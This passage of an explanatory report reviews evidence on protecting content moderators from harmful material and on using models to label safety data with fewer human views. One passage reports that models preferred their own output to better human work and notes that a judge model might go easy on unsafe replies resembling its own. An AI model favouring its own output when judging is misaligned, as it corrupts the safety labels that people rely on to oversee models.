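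The table grades the evidence as strong (many randomised trials), moderate (at least one well-run randomised trial), weak (surveys, or small or flawed experiments) or very weak (no comparison group).

| Measure | What the studies suggest | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed blur or greyscale | No benefit to mood, anxiety or intrusions in one session | Moderate |
| Blur that the viewer adjusts | Slightly better mood, less expected exhaustion | Weak |
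| Cartoon filters on video | Less negative emotion | Weak |
| Softened hate speech | No benefit to mood or fatigue | Weak |
| Resilience training | Trauma symptoms level, burnout slightly up | Very weak |
| Uplifting pictures or videos | Mixed, with possible harm to experienced moderators | Weak |
| Imagining bulletproof glass | No benefit in one session | Moderate |
| Recalling a memory, then playing Tetris | Fewer intrusions after other kinds of trauma | Moderate |
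| Talking to colleagues | Goes with less distress | Weak |
| Trauma-focused therapy | Fewer symptoms in people who have PTSD | Strong |

### How the viewing tools are meant to work

Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, explain why showing moderators images in greyscale might help. Colour attracts attention and increases emotional arousal, which makes a picture easier to remember, and people associate red in particular with negative emotions. A moderator should therefore find a wound less shocking in grey and have fewer intrusive memories of it. Blurring is meant to have the same effect by hiding upsetting details, such as injuries and facial expressions.

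Both tools could also backfire. Someone who sees a blurred figure on the ground may imagine a corpse when the person is only asleep. Imagined details can provoke much the same feelings as real ones. The effort of imagining them may also link the picture to more things that later remind the viewer of it.

For text, researchers in South Korea built *HateBuffer*, a tool that hides the name of the group a comment attacks and replaces offensive phrases with milder ones. In the full version, moderators can click to see the original words.

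### What happened in the image trials

*Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, 2019) reports the first trial, which took place at Google with working moderators and real review queues. Moderators reviewed unmodified images for two weeks, then modified ones for another two. The images were greyscale for 76 people and blurred for 37, and moderators could still bring up the original. They rated their mood at the end of each two-week period. Positive mood improved with greyscale and got worse with blur, which moderators found frustrating. Neither tool changed negative mood.

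This trial had the most realistic setting, but no group viewed ordinary images for the full four weeks. If the images were milder or the workload lighter in the second fortnight, moods could have improved even without greyscale.

*Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020) compared unblurred images with five kinds of blur. Two were fixed (medium and strong). With the other three, crowdworkers could adjust the blur with a slider, click to unblur a small area permanently, or hover the mouse over an area to unblur it briefly. People using the slider reported more positive mood than those who saw unblurred images. Those using the hover tool expected the job to be less exhausting. For example, 18% thought they would feel emotionally drained by such work, compared with 40% of those with no blur.

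These gains are small, and each person judged only nine images, three of them harmless, in about 14 minutes. Their answers about exhaustion were therefore guesses about a job they hadn't done. Das and colleagues compared several designs on many measures, so a few of the differences could be due to chance. They found no reliable difference in comfort or negative mood.

### A larger test found no benefit

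In their first study, Lewitzka and colleagues randomly assigned 309 American crowdworkers to see greyscale, blurred or unmodified versions of the same 32 images. Most of the images were disturbing, such as pictures of dead bodies, torture and cruelty to animals. Participants decided whether each image broke rules modelled on Facebook's. They rated their mood and anxiety before and after the task. Then they read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images involuntarily came to mind.

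The task made people feel worse by about the same amount in all three groups. The results for mood and anxiety were roughly 17 to 25 times more likely if the tools made no difference than if they did. The tools also didn't reliably change how many intrusions people had, or how vivid or distressing the intrusions were. People who saw blurred images had about 42% more intrusions than those who saw the originals, but the confidence interval ran from 6% fewer to 112% more. The study was large enough to detect a small-to-medium effect, so a smaller benefit is still possible.

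In the second study, 365 people chose whether to view the images unmodified, in greyscale or blurred, as moderators at Facebook can. Seventy per cent chose the unmodified images, and about half of those people said they wanted their decisions to be accurate. Of the rest, 59 chose greyscale and 51 chose blur. Anxiety and positive mood changed by about the same amount whether or not people had chosen a modified version. Negative mood rose slightly less among those who had (*d* = 0.18), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

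People who chose modified images had about as many intrusions as the others (8.8 compared with 9.2) but found them more distressing (*d* = 0.31). This doesn't show that the tools made the intrusions worse, because people who are sensitive to graphic images have more reason to choose a blur and would probably find the memories more upsetting anyway. Distress was also the only one of six intrusion features that differed reliably, and six independent tests would produce at least one such difference about 26% of the time even if the tools had no effect.

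### Could expectation explain the earlier gains?

The moderators at Google knew that their images had changed and could probably guess why. Someone who expects greyscale to help may feel better because of that expectation, or may report feeling better because the researchers seem to want that. The first study by Lewitzka and colleagues removed most of the expectation by showing each person only one version and not telling them that it might protect them, and it found no benefit.

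In the second study, about two thirds of those who chose greyscale and half of those who chose blur said it had reduced the images' impact, but their anxiety scores rose as much as everyone else's. A company that only asks moderators whether they like its viewing tools could easily conclude that the tools work even if they don't reduce anxiety.

Expectation doesn't explain everything. It should have made blur improve mood at Google, as greyscale did, but blur made mood worse. People in the second study also expected their choice to help, yet their mood scores were no better. How much control people had may matter too. The slider let them decide how much of each image to see, while Lewitzka's participants made one choice for the whole session.

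The three studies also agree more than they first appear to, because none found a reliable change in negative mood, which a tool for reducing distress should improve. The earlier improvements were in positive mood and expected exhaustion.

Some results for video are more encouraging. *Exploring intervention techniques to alleviate negative emotions* compared six techniques in one online experiment and two controlled studies, and found that a filter that makes video look like a cartoon reduced negative emotions. An earlier study cited by Lewitzka and colleagues found that artistic filters made surgical images less repulsive. But its participants saw both versions, so they could have guessed that the filtered images were supposed to seem milder.

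A session of about half an hour can't show whether blur or greyscale helps full-time moderators. Only 8% of the participants in Lewitzka's first study and 5% in the second said they had ever moderated content, and some of them may have meant removing spam. Moderators may review hundreds of items a day, including videos, often with less than 30 seconds for each. A tool might reduce their fatigue over months even if it doesn't reduce anxiety in one session. But Lewitzka and colleagues argue that if hiding details doesn't soften the impact of 32 images, there is reason to doubt that it will work for worse material under more pressure.

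Employers should still offer these tools, because some people prefer them. But blurred images should count towards any limits employers set on exposure.

### Accuracy and speed

A blur strong enough to hide upsetting details may also hide what an annotator needs to see. In the experiment by Das and colleagues, accuracy was about 12 percentage points lower with the medium fixed blur than with no blur, and 27 points lower with the strong one. In a dataset of 50,000 images with one label each, that would mean roughly 6,000 more wrong labels with the medium blur and 13,500 more with the strong one. The Google trial found no significant loss of accuracy, although Das and colleagues present their result as consistent with it.

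When people could clear the blur themselves, their accuracy with the hover and click tools was almost identical to the unblurred condition. It was about five points lower with the slider, but that difference could be chance. None of the designs reliably changed how long the work took. But the click tool required far more clicks, and people using it expected more exhaustion than those using the hover tool. Of the five designs, hovering looks like the best choice for images.

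Lewitzka and colleagues found no loss of accuracy. Each group correctly identified an average of about 13.5 of 14 clear violations. This is a weak test, because they chose images that people could recognise when blurred and excluded anyone who made more than three mistakes on clear violations. It doesn't show whether accuracy would drop on difficult images, where a small detail may decide the label.

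*HateBuffer* tested softened text with 80 people, who reviewed 100 comments, half of them hateful, in one of four versions: the original text, text with the targets of the hate hidden, text with milder phrases, or text with both changes and an option to reveal the original. Mood got worse in all four groups, with no reliable difference between them, although 75% of those who saw milder phrases felt that the tool protected them. With only 20 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

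Accuracy was between 75% and 80% in all four groups. But people who saw milder phrases took an average of 26 minutes, compared with 18 for those who saw the original text. Workers with a fixed quota would therefore spend 44% longer on hateful comments.

The tool also made the comments seem less hateful. People rated the hateful ones 3.94 out of 5 for severity in their original form and about 3.6 in the modified versions. This would distort a safety dataset that records how severe people find each comment, though it may not matter to a moderator who only has to keep or delete a comment. The researchers used a dataset in which people had already marked the offensive words, so a team with unlabelled text would need software to find those words first. The researchers also picked the replacements by hand from a model's suggestions.

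### A resilience programme at TaskUs

The vendor TaskUs gives its moderators regular resilience sessions during paid time, with exercises such as calming the nervous system, managing self-talk and using music. Mental health professionals and trained coaches run the sessions, and attendance is 80% to 90%. This is an advantage over programmes that moderators have no time to use.

*Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (2025), by TaskUs researchers, analysed surveys of 311 moderators in the programme. Only 131 had a third survey. The surveys ran for 18 months, but the study followed those 131 people for about 11 months, on average from their third month to their fourteenth. The table shows their average scores.

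| Measure | Range | First survey | Last survey | Reliable change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary traumatic stress | 10 to 50 | 20.2 | 21.2 | No |
| Burnout | 10 to 50 | 16.9 | 18.0 | Yes, slightly worse |
| Resilience | 0 to 40 | 35.7 | 34.9 | Yes, slightly worse |
| Satisfaction from helping people | 10 to 50 | 45.2 | 43.6 | Yes, slightly worse |

The abstract lists burnout among the scores that declined, but burnout rose. The changes were all small, and average secondary traumatic stress stayed in the low range (a score of 22 or less). This is evidence that moderators who stay at this company for a year don't, on average, report much worse symptoms.

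The researchers suggest that the programme probably helped to keep secondary traumatic stress steady, but the study can't show this, because the scores might have stayed steady without it. In the anonymous survey by Spence's group, distress was unrelated to how long people had been moderators, and most of them had probably never been in this programme. The researchers also compare their moderators' resilience favourably with that of ambulance crews and combat troops. But the moderators scored just as high in the first survey, when they had been in the job for two months on average, so the training can't explain much of their resilience.

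Hiring may explain some of that early advantage. TaskUs gives applicants a psychological test meant to predict who will do well as a moderator and avoid problems such as secondary traumatic stress. Such tests could keep some vulnerable people out of harmful work, but they don't reduce how much harmful content successful applicants see. People with no psychiatric history can still become ill, as the moderator in Barcelona did.

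The loss of participants is another problem. Some people may have joined too late to reach a third survey, while others may have left the company or declined to answer, and the researchers don't know how many did which. The published averages allow a comparison at the second survey, which all 311 people completed. For the 180 people with no third survey, average burnout at that point was:

(311 × 18.65 − 131 × 17.66) ÷ 180 ≈ 19.4

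The 131 who remained had averaged 17.7, so the people missing from the final results were already somewhat more burned out. The last survey therefore probably makes the workforce look healthier than it was.

Every author worked for TaskUs, which has a commercial interest in showing that its moderators are well. The researchers were separate from the team that ran the programme, and they promised confidentiality, but some moderators may still have played down their symptoms.

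An earlier study of the programme's first version had similar strengths and weaknesses. *No Evidence of Protection* (McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the earlier study, burnout and secondary traumatic stress were stable over three months, while resilience and satisfaction fell slightly.

The TaskUs researchers argue that it would be unethical to deny some moderators the programme to create a control group. This assumes that the programme works, which a trial would test. TaskUs could instead introduce new sessions in randomly chosen teams a few months before the others, so that everyone eventually got them. The researchers suggest comparing two versions of the programme, which would also be fair but would show only which version was better.

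TaskUs also promotes regular wellness screenings, which its web page *Measuring content moderator wellness* describes as "one of the most effective ways" to limit the effects of the work. A questionnaire can identify people who are struggling, but it helps them only if they answer honestly and then get treatment or less exposure.

### Kittens, landscapes and imaginary glass

*Awe Versus Aww* describes an experiment with 387 people, almost all of whom had worked or volunteered as moderators. They reviewed social media posts, many of them racist, sexist or threatening, and could take a 30-second break after every 20 posts. During breaks they saw pictures of baby animals, pictures of beautiful landscapes or just the words "Take a break!"

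The pictures didn't reduce stress. Among moderators with more than two years' experience, those who saw pictures had more fatigue and emotional distress than those who saw only the words. The differences in distress were fairly large (*d* = 0.64 for animals and 0.77 for landscapes). The researchers suggest that the pictures may have reminded experienced moderators of the innocence they were trying to protect, but they didn't test this.

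The harm may not be real either. A survey setup error let people choose one of three links instead of having software assign them at random. The researchers measured distress only after the task, so they couldn't check whether the groups had started out equally distressed. In the experiment with cartoon filters, positive videos between items reduced negative emotions. Employers have no good reason to show moderators kittens during breaks, but moderators who like looking at them can continue.

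McDonough and colleagues tested the advice to imagine bulletproof glass in front of the screen, which guides for journalists have recommended. They randomly assigned 202 people to review disturbing images with or without this instruction, and reminded the first group three times. The instruction made no difference to mood, anxiety or intrusions. Like the blur experiment from the same laboratory, this was a single session with online participants. But a technique meant to work during viewing should have shown some effect, so there is now good reason to drop it from training for moderators and red-teamers.

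### Why Tetris might stop intrusions

The Tetris exercise is meant to weaken a memory after someone has seen something terrible. The person briefly recalls one intrusive image, then plays the game for about 20 minutes, mentally rotating each block before it lands. The theory is that intrusive memories are mostly visual, and that the game uses the same limited mental capacity as recalling them. With less capacity available, the brain would store the image again in a weaker form, and it would come back less often.

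The first step seems to matter. *A summary review of the development of using a brief imagery-competing task* explains that researchers don't expect Tetris alone to reduce intrusions. It also warns that not every distraction will work, since verbal tasks have increased intrusions in some laboratory studies.

*Reducing intrusive memories after trauma via an imagery-competing task intervention* reports a trial of the exercise with 86 intensive-care staff in the UK who had intrusive memories from the COVID-19 pandemic. In the fourth week, those who had started straight away had a median of one intrusive memory, compared with 10 for those still waiting for access. But some of that benefit could have come from attention from the researchers.

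In *A digital imagery-competing task intervention for stopping intrusive memories* (2026), Beckenstrom, Bonsall and colleagues dealt with this problem by giving a comparison group equal attention. They assigned 40 health workers to the Tetris exercise, 39 to listening to Mozart and 20 to usual care. The Tetris and Mozart groups each had an hour-long guided session and could then repeat their exercise whenever they liked. In the fourth week, the median number of intrusive memories was 0.5 in the Tetris group and 5 in each of the other two. The benefit lasted for the six months of the trial, even though some participants continued to face traumatic events at work.

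*Visuospatial imagery-competing task interventions for reducing intrusive memories following real-world trauma* (Allahim, Alsallal and colleagues, 2026) pooled five trials with 359 people, not including the trial with Mozart. The exercise reduced intrusions by about seven a week, with a confidence interval from four to ten. Allahim and colleagues rate this result as moderately certain. They found a much less certain effect on PTSD symptoms overall, and two trials they couldn't pool found no benefit. They want larger trials by independent researchers, since the group that developed the exercise has done much of the research.

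Health workers are a reasonable comparison for moderators because both repeatedly encounter new trauma at work. But each session deals with one image, which may suit a nurse with a few recurring memories better than a moderator with fragments of hundreds of videos. Moderators are also unlikely to have seven fewer intrusions a week, because those in the international sample studied by Gauthier and colleagues averaged only six or seven to begin with.

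Some workplaces are already trying the idea. *Tetris after distressing content* (2026), from New Zealand's Classification Office, recommends the game. Employers who do the same should teach the full exercise, because the trials didn't test a quick game at lunchtime. A trial with moderators would be easy to run, since the exercise needs only one guided hour and no therapist.

### Counselling and peer support

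Employers offer counselling both to prevent illness and to treat it, but the evidence for treatment is much stronger. Randomised trials have shown that therapies focused on the trauma reduce PTSD symptoms, according to Allahim and colleagues. Most early psychological therapies have failed to prevent PTSD.

General counselling may not be enough for people who view abuse. *Study shows emotional toll faced by police staff analysing child sex abuse* (Medical Xpress, 2021) reports on research that recommended support suited to the type of trauma instead. Workers also need to trust the counsellor, and many moderators don't.

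In surveys, moderators and police investigators who talked to colleagues had fewer symptoms, but this doesn't show that talking was the reason. Employers can give teams time to talk without waiting for a clinical trial, but they shouldn't make anyone describe what they saw. Allahim and colleagues warn that a single session of formal psychological debriefing soon after a trauma can make some people worse. Companies that want to debrief red-teamers should keep the sessions voluntary and check whether people feel better afterwards.

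Therapy also has practical limits. Beckenstrom and colleagues note that trauma-focused treatment usually takes 8 to 12 sessions with a specialist, and that experts don't recommend it for people who still face trauma. A moderator with PTSD who goes back to the same queue after each appointment may be unable to get the best-supported treatment. Employers should move anyone who needs this treatment to harmless work without cutting their pay.

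## Can models do the labelling without lowering data quality?

Models can do most of the labelling without much loss of quality when people would largely agree on the labels. They are less reliable on borderline material, and on posts about particular groups, where the right label depends on who is judging. People still need to check a sample of even a good model's work. This arrangement, called model-assisted labelling, can greatly reduce the number of items people view, but the items left tend to be harder to label and are more often harmful.

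### Measuring the quality of labels

The simplest measure is how often a model's labels match people's. It can mislead when most items have the same label. Suppose a person and a model each call 10% of messages harmful but choose them at random. They would still agree on 82% of the messages (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

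If the two actually agreed on 91%, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, say that values above 0.4 generally count as acceptable and values above 0.8 as exceptionally good.

Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a model and two experts judged whether counselling replies were harmful. They agreed on 78% to 87% of the replies, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. Kappa can also look poor when a model makes few mistakes. In *MME-Safety* (2026), GPT-4o and human annotators nearly always agreed on whether a reply was relevant, but kappa was 0.63 because nearly all the replies were relevant. A team should therefore report raw agreement, kappa and the share of items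 that are harmful.

These figures don't show which mistakes a model makes. Scattered errors may do little damage to a filter trained on the labels, but the filter will learn consistent ones, such as marking one dialect as abusive. Teams should therefore check errors separately for each type of harm, language and dialect. They should also test the trained filter, since correcting many labels may barely improve it.

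### Labelling from a written policy

A conventional filter learns from thousands of labelled examples without being given the rules that the annotators followed, so the team has to retrain it if the rules change. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes models that work from the rules directly. A developer supplies a written policy and the text to classify. The model reasons about how the policy applies and gives a verdict, which the developer can check against the model's reasoning. The developer can change a rule by editing the policy.

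People still had to view harmful content to make this possible. OpenAI based these models on Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that it trained by rewarding answers that matched human experts' judgments. A team also needs some human labels to check whether its policy works.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports accuracy of 46.3% for the larger model and 43.6% for the smaller one when they applied several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference labels for every policy, so a model could score low overall while being accurate on each policy. For example, with a hypothetical ten policies and independent errors, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each would score 46.3% overall. On two public tests, the models' F1 scores were between 79% and 83%. OpenAI also observed that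 classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels could still do better.

Newer general-purpose models follow policies better. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) compared several of these models with gpt-oss-safeguard and with their own filter, built at the AI company Reflection. Their filter learned its policy from about 60,000 records labelled by a panel of models, and from another model's scores on about 107,000 more, so it doesn't read a written one. The last column of the table shows how many harmful replies each model caught when it could flag at most 5% of safe ones.

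| Model | F1, users' requests | F1, chatbots' replies | Harmful replies caught at the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 88.8% | 89.0% | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 80.3% | 31.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% | 81.3% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.1% | 78.6% | 39.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 76.5% | 67.9% | 35.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 74.7% | 64.7% | 31.0% |

Reflection built both the winning filter and the test, and three model judges labelled the test's replies. The reply results therefore measure each model's agreement with other models, not with people. On four public sets of requests with their original labels, the filter's average F1 was 81.6%. It rose to 94.1% after the researchers removed the 16% of requests whose labels two models flagged as inconsistent with Reflection's policy. Some removals were fair, because each set had its own labelling rules.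 But this method can also remove difficult requests that the models got wrong.

It is also unclear whether models follow the policy they receive or a built-in notion of harm. *LPG* (2026) tested this by deleting only the rule that an unsafe text had broken, which made "safe" the correct answer. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its label to safe in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which was designed to apply custom policies, did so in only 36%. A team that plans to revise its policy could run the same test before trusting the new labels. Accuracy also varies between tests. The 4-billion-parameter version of *AdaGuard* (2026), another model for custom policies, was 89.3% accurate on one test and 71.8% on another.

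### Passing on the doubtful cases

A team can let the model decide the cases it is likely to get right and send the others to people. In *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026), the model chooses one of four answers: yes, no, not enough evidence, or not clearly covered by the rules. A second, simpler model then uses the probabilities the first model assigned to its options and the confidence it stated to estimate the chance that the answer is correct. If the estimate is below a threshold, a person reviews the item.

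Items with too little evidence go to senior reviewers, while items the rules don't cover lead to a policy change or retraining. A clearer rule could settle many similar items without anyone having to view them all.

On a set of 1,500 items that included video, the models were right about 80% to 90% of the time. If only the wrong answers had been sent to people, they would have had about 150 to 300 items to review. In practice, sorting also sends people some correct answers and misses some wrong ones. Bachar and colleagues found that their method balanced accuracy and cost better than existing ways of estimating a model's uncertainty.

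They set the threshold by comparing the cost of a review with the cost of a mistake. The cost of a review was the reviewer's time multiplied by their hourly pay, and the cost of a mistake came mainly from customers who might leave. Neither cost included harm to the reviewer. A company could add a charge to the cost of a review for exposure to severe content, which would send fewer such items to people but let more errors through.

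This arrangement works only if the model's confidence is lower when it makes mistakes. Ovalle and colleagues found that reasoning models' scores cluster near 0 or 1, so the scores barely distinguish doubtful verdicts from reliable ones. This is why DeepSeek did well on F1 but caught only 31% of harmful replies at the 5% limit. Bachar and colleagues found that asking a model to reason step by step inflated its confidence.

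### Choosing a few items for experts

Active learning uses a model to find the items whose human labels would improve it most. Krause and Chang, who work on ads at Google, first give a model a description of a problem such as clickbait and have it label a very large collection of ads. Software then groups similar ads within each label and looks for places where the "clickbait" and "harmless" groups overlap. It picks pairs of ads that are nearly alike but have different labels, and human experts judge them. The team retrains the model on some of the expert labels, tests it on the rest, and repeats the process until the model stops improving.

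They compared this process with training on about 100,000 crowdworkers' labels. The figures are kappas between each trained model and the experts.

| Model and task | About 100,000 crowd labels | A few hundred expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model, easier task | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Larger model, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Smaller model, easier task | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Smaller model, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 |

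The larger model improved a great deal, while the smaller one did about as well as before with far fewer labels. But the comparison changed two things: experts replaced crowdworkers, and the team chose the items differently. The crowdworkers' agreement with the experts was only 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one, so better labels may explain much of the gain. Krause and Chang say that experts need to agree with one another at a kappa above 0.8 for the method to beat crowd labels reliably. All the trained models also scored well below the experts' agreement with one another, which was about 0.8.

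About 5% of the crowd-labelled ads broke the rules, so people viewed roughly 5,000 such ads for each task. For the easier task, pairs of experts labelled about 650 ads, of which around 40% broke the rules. Two experts saw each ad, so they viewed rule-breaking ads about 520 times in total. This cut total exposure by about 90%, but made the share of rule-breaking ads in an expert's queue eight times as high. Clickbait is mild, but the same calculation would apply to videos of violence.

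Using models reduces annotators' exposure to harmful content less if a team needs a fixed number of harmful examples. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* used existing models to pick out tweets that might be hateful. Annotators found that 14.1% of the selected tweets were hateful, compared with less than 3% of tweets in general. The final set of 4,999 tweets contained about 700 hateful ones. Finding that many by random sampling would have meant reading more than 23,000 tweets, so the models spared annotators a lot of harmless reading, but the annotators still saw as many hateful tweets as they would have with random sampling.

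The rule for selecting which tweets to label also affects how much hate annotators see. The same researchers later simulated active learning on their dataset and found that it could locate about 80% of the hateful tweets at half the cost. One rule selected the tweets with the least certain model predictions, and another selected those the model rated most likely to be hateful. The second rule is good at finding rare abuse, but it exposes annotators to as much hate as possible.

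### Replacing human preferences

Chatbot developers have traditionally paid people to compare two replies and choose the better one, then trained the chatbot to produce replies like those chosen. Making a chatbot less harmful this way requires people to read a lot of harmful replies.

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a training method from 2022, used a model to make that comparison. Anthropic wrote a short list of principles, had a model criticise and rewrite its own replies to follow them, and trained the model on the rewritten versions. Next, a model read pairs of replies and chose the one that fitted a principle better. These choices replaced human judgments about harm in the rest of the training. People still compared replies for helpfulness, and red-teamers had written many of the prompts. OpenAI has since gone further by training its reasoning models on the text of its safety policies.

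A model that judges replies may be biased towards its own. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported that models preferred their own output to better human work on tasks drawn from its research. Epoch didn't test safety labelling, but a model with the same bias might be too lenient about unsafe replies that resemble its own. Ovalle and colleagues used different models to label their training data and their test data, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since models from different companies can make the same mistakes. Teams should also compare error rates on human-written replies and on replies from the judge's own family of models.

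### How closely do model labels match people's?

Several comparisons give an idea of how well models currently label data. In *BabelSafe* (2026), ten people per item checked model-made labels in 13 language settings. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) and *IndicSafe* (2026) both covered Hindi, Bengali and Marathi.

| Study | Material | Match between model and people |
|---|---|---|
| Ovalle and colleagues | English requests and replies | 88% and 83% agreement |
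| *BabelSafe* | Plain harmful and harmless queries | 88.1% agreement |
| *BabelSafe* | Replies close to the policy's limits | 72.6% agreement |
| *IndicSafeEval* | Replies labelled safe or unsafe | Kappa 0.81 to 0.84 |
| *IndicSafe* | Labels that could include "ambiguous" | Kappa 0.65 to 0.69 |
| *MME-Safety* | Severity of harm in image-and-text items | Kappa 0.90 |
| *MHSafeEval* | Counselling replies | Kappa 0.33 to 0.39 |

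The difficulty of the items seems to explain much of the variation. The two studies of Indian languages got quite different results, while the differences between languages within each study were small. In *IndicSafe*, kappa was 0.71 for harmful instructions but 0.56 for tricky or ambiguous prompts. People also disagree about difficult items. In *Paved with True Intents*, kappa between annotators was 0.55 on prompts that mostly came from a filter's mistakes. A model that agrees only moderately with one annotator on such prompts might therefore be doing as well as another person would.

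Error rates also vary by type of harm. At the 5% limit, the Iris filter caught 87.5% of harmful requests about fraud but only 61.1% of those about chemical weapons. An average would hide this difference, and a team using the filter to label data about chemical weapons would miss many harmful requests. The filter's makers tested it only on English conversations.

Automated moderation has been particularly weak on dialect. Suvarna and colleagues cite earlier research in which hate-speech detectors were racially biased because they couldn't handle dialect or reclaimed slurs. Good results in standard Hindi or English are little evidence that a model can label dialect accurately. To check, a team would need people who speak the dialect to label a test set.

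Changing the model could also change many labels, because models disagree with one another. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that each pair of models tested gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of items in a well-known safety dataset, even when both models came from the same family. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), agreement between automated safety judges ranged from a kappa of 0.47 to 0.66.

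*AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) found that professional moderators were still more accurate than the models it tested, particularly on complicated cases. Those models are now more than a year old, so the gap may have narrowed. But as models improve, the human labels used to check them must also be better, and a label from one tired annotator isn't reliable enough. *The Evolution of LLM Adoption in Industry Data Curation Practices* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that people who manage data at Google had started using "silver" datasets labelled mostly by models. They kept "golden" datasets made by experts, and added "super-golden" ones, made by teams of experts, to measure models against.

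### Whose judgment does a model reproduce?

Some items may have no single correct label. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) describes DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations with more than 100 human safety judgments each. Agreement among the raters is very low, at 0.20 on a measure similar to kappa. A majority label is the same whether 55 or 95 of 100 people call a reply unsafe, and Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* criticises such labels for hiding the difference.

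Some of this disagreement is between people inside and outside the group a post targets. In the ratings that Suvarna and colleagues collected, people outside the targeted group called posts toxic more often overall, especially posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people. But for posts about Asian people, they more often missed harm that Asian annotators saw. Judged against the targeted group's labels, existing moderation tools were right only 63.6% of the time on average.

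Models' ratings match those of some groups better than others. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, compared ratings of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness from 23 open models with ratings from people. The models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated annotators. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' agreement with White annotators and with Black annotators differed by an average of 0.047 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.089 for models without that training. The models matched men's and women's ratings equally well.

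Occhipinti and colleagues tried to fix this by telling models to answer as, for example, a Black woman or an older man. The instruction moved the models' ratings closer to those of majority groups but further from those of minority groups, and the effect was strongest for offensiveness. Teams shouldn't use such prompts as a substitute for people from the group. They can spare these people unnecessary exposure, but still need to ask them to rate a sample.

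*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes a more formal check. It takes three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label and measures agreement again. The model passes if the researchers can be confident that disagreement has risen by no more than 10%. About 100 items are often enough, so a team could decide whether to use a model after roughly 300 human judgments.

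Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, many of them unrelated to safety. The models passed in 35% of the 201 combinations, or 47% when each used the prompting method that suited it best. The higher figure somewhat overstates what a team could expect, because the team wouldn't know the best method in advance. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one method, but no model passed on the Measuring-Hate-Speech dataset.

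A model can also pass the test without representing everyone. In simulations, a model that followed the larger of two groups usually passed. On DICES-350, four models passed overall, but only one passed in every demographic group. If a dataset is meant to record how different groups react to abuse, the team should run the test separately for each group.

### Correcting a model with a small human sample

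Teams often need an average rather than a label for every item, such as the share of a chatbot's conversations that contain something harmful. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, combines many model labels with a few human ones:

estimate = average model label + average of (human label − model label) in a random sample

Suppose a model labels 10,000 randomly chosen transcripts and flags 12% as harmful. People then label a random 400 of them. In that sample, the model alone flags 4% and people alone flag 2%. The model is therefore flagging 2 percentage points too many, and the estimate is:

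12% + (2% − 4%) = 10%

The uncertainty comes from both sets of labels. The difference between the human and model labels is −1 for 4% of the sample, +1 for 2% and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.06 − 0.02², or 0.0596. The variance of the model's labels is 0.12 × 0.88, or 0.1056. The standard error is:

√(0.0596 ÷ 400 + 0.1056 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 0.0126, or about 1.3 percentage points

The true share is therefore probably between 7.5% and 12.5%. People would have to label about 564 transcripts (0.09 ÷ 0.0001596) to get the same precision from human labels alone. Using the model spares them from viewing about 164 transcripts, about 16 of which are harmful.

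That is a modest saving, but it grows quickly as the model improves. If only 1% of transcripts were flagged by the model alone and another 1% by people alone, the same 400 human labels would be as useful as about 1,740 without the model. A poor model can make the estimate worse. In the original example, if people and the model disagreed on more than about 9% of transcripts, the team would get a better estimate by ignoring the model and using only the 400 human labels.

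The method corrects the average but not the individual labels. Across all 10,000 transcripts, the model would have wrongly flagged about 400 and missed about 200. A third of the transcripts marked harmful would be harmless, even though kappa would be a respectable 0.69. This might be fine for tracking whether a chatbot is getting safer, but the labels would be a poor basis for training a filter without further checks.

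The human sample has to be random. A team can't reuse the items from active learning as a typical sample, because the software selected them for being hard. The people checking should also label each transcript before they see the model's answer. AAPOR (2026) warns in its training material that showing people a model's suggestions can lead to automation bias, a tendency to accept them.

### Do people get the worst of what is left?

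Automation often leaves people with a higher share of bad items to review. That share rose from about 5% to 40% in Google's ads experiment, and from under 3% to 14.1% when models selected tweets. Low agreement on filters' mistakes and borderline replies suggests that the remaining items can also be harder to label.

The items a model finds hard to label aren't necessarily the most disturbing ones. A model can be confident about a video of a beheading and unsure about a sarcastic joke. If the team sends people only the items the model is unsure about, the model may handle much of the most graphic material and leave people with jokes, slang and arguments about context. If the team sends people the most severe items, because mistakes about them have serious consequences, people will have to watch the beheadings. Meta's reviewers now handle both severe and complicated posts, so they may see both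 kinds of material.

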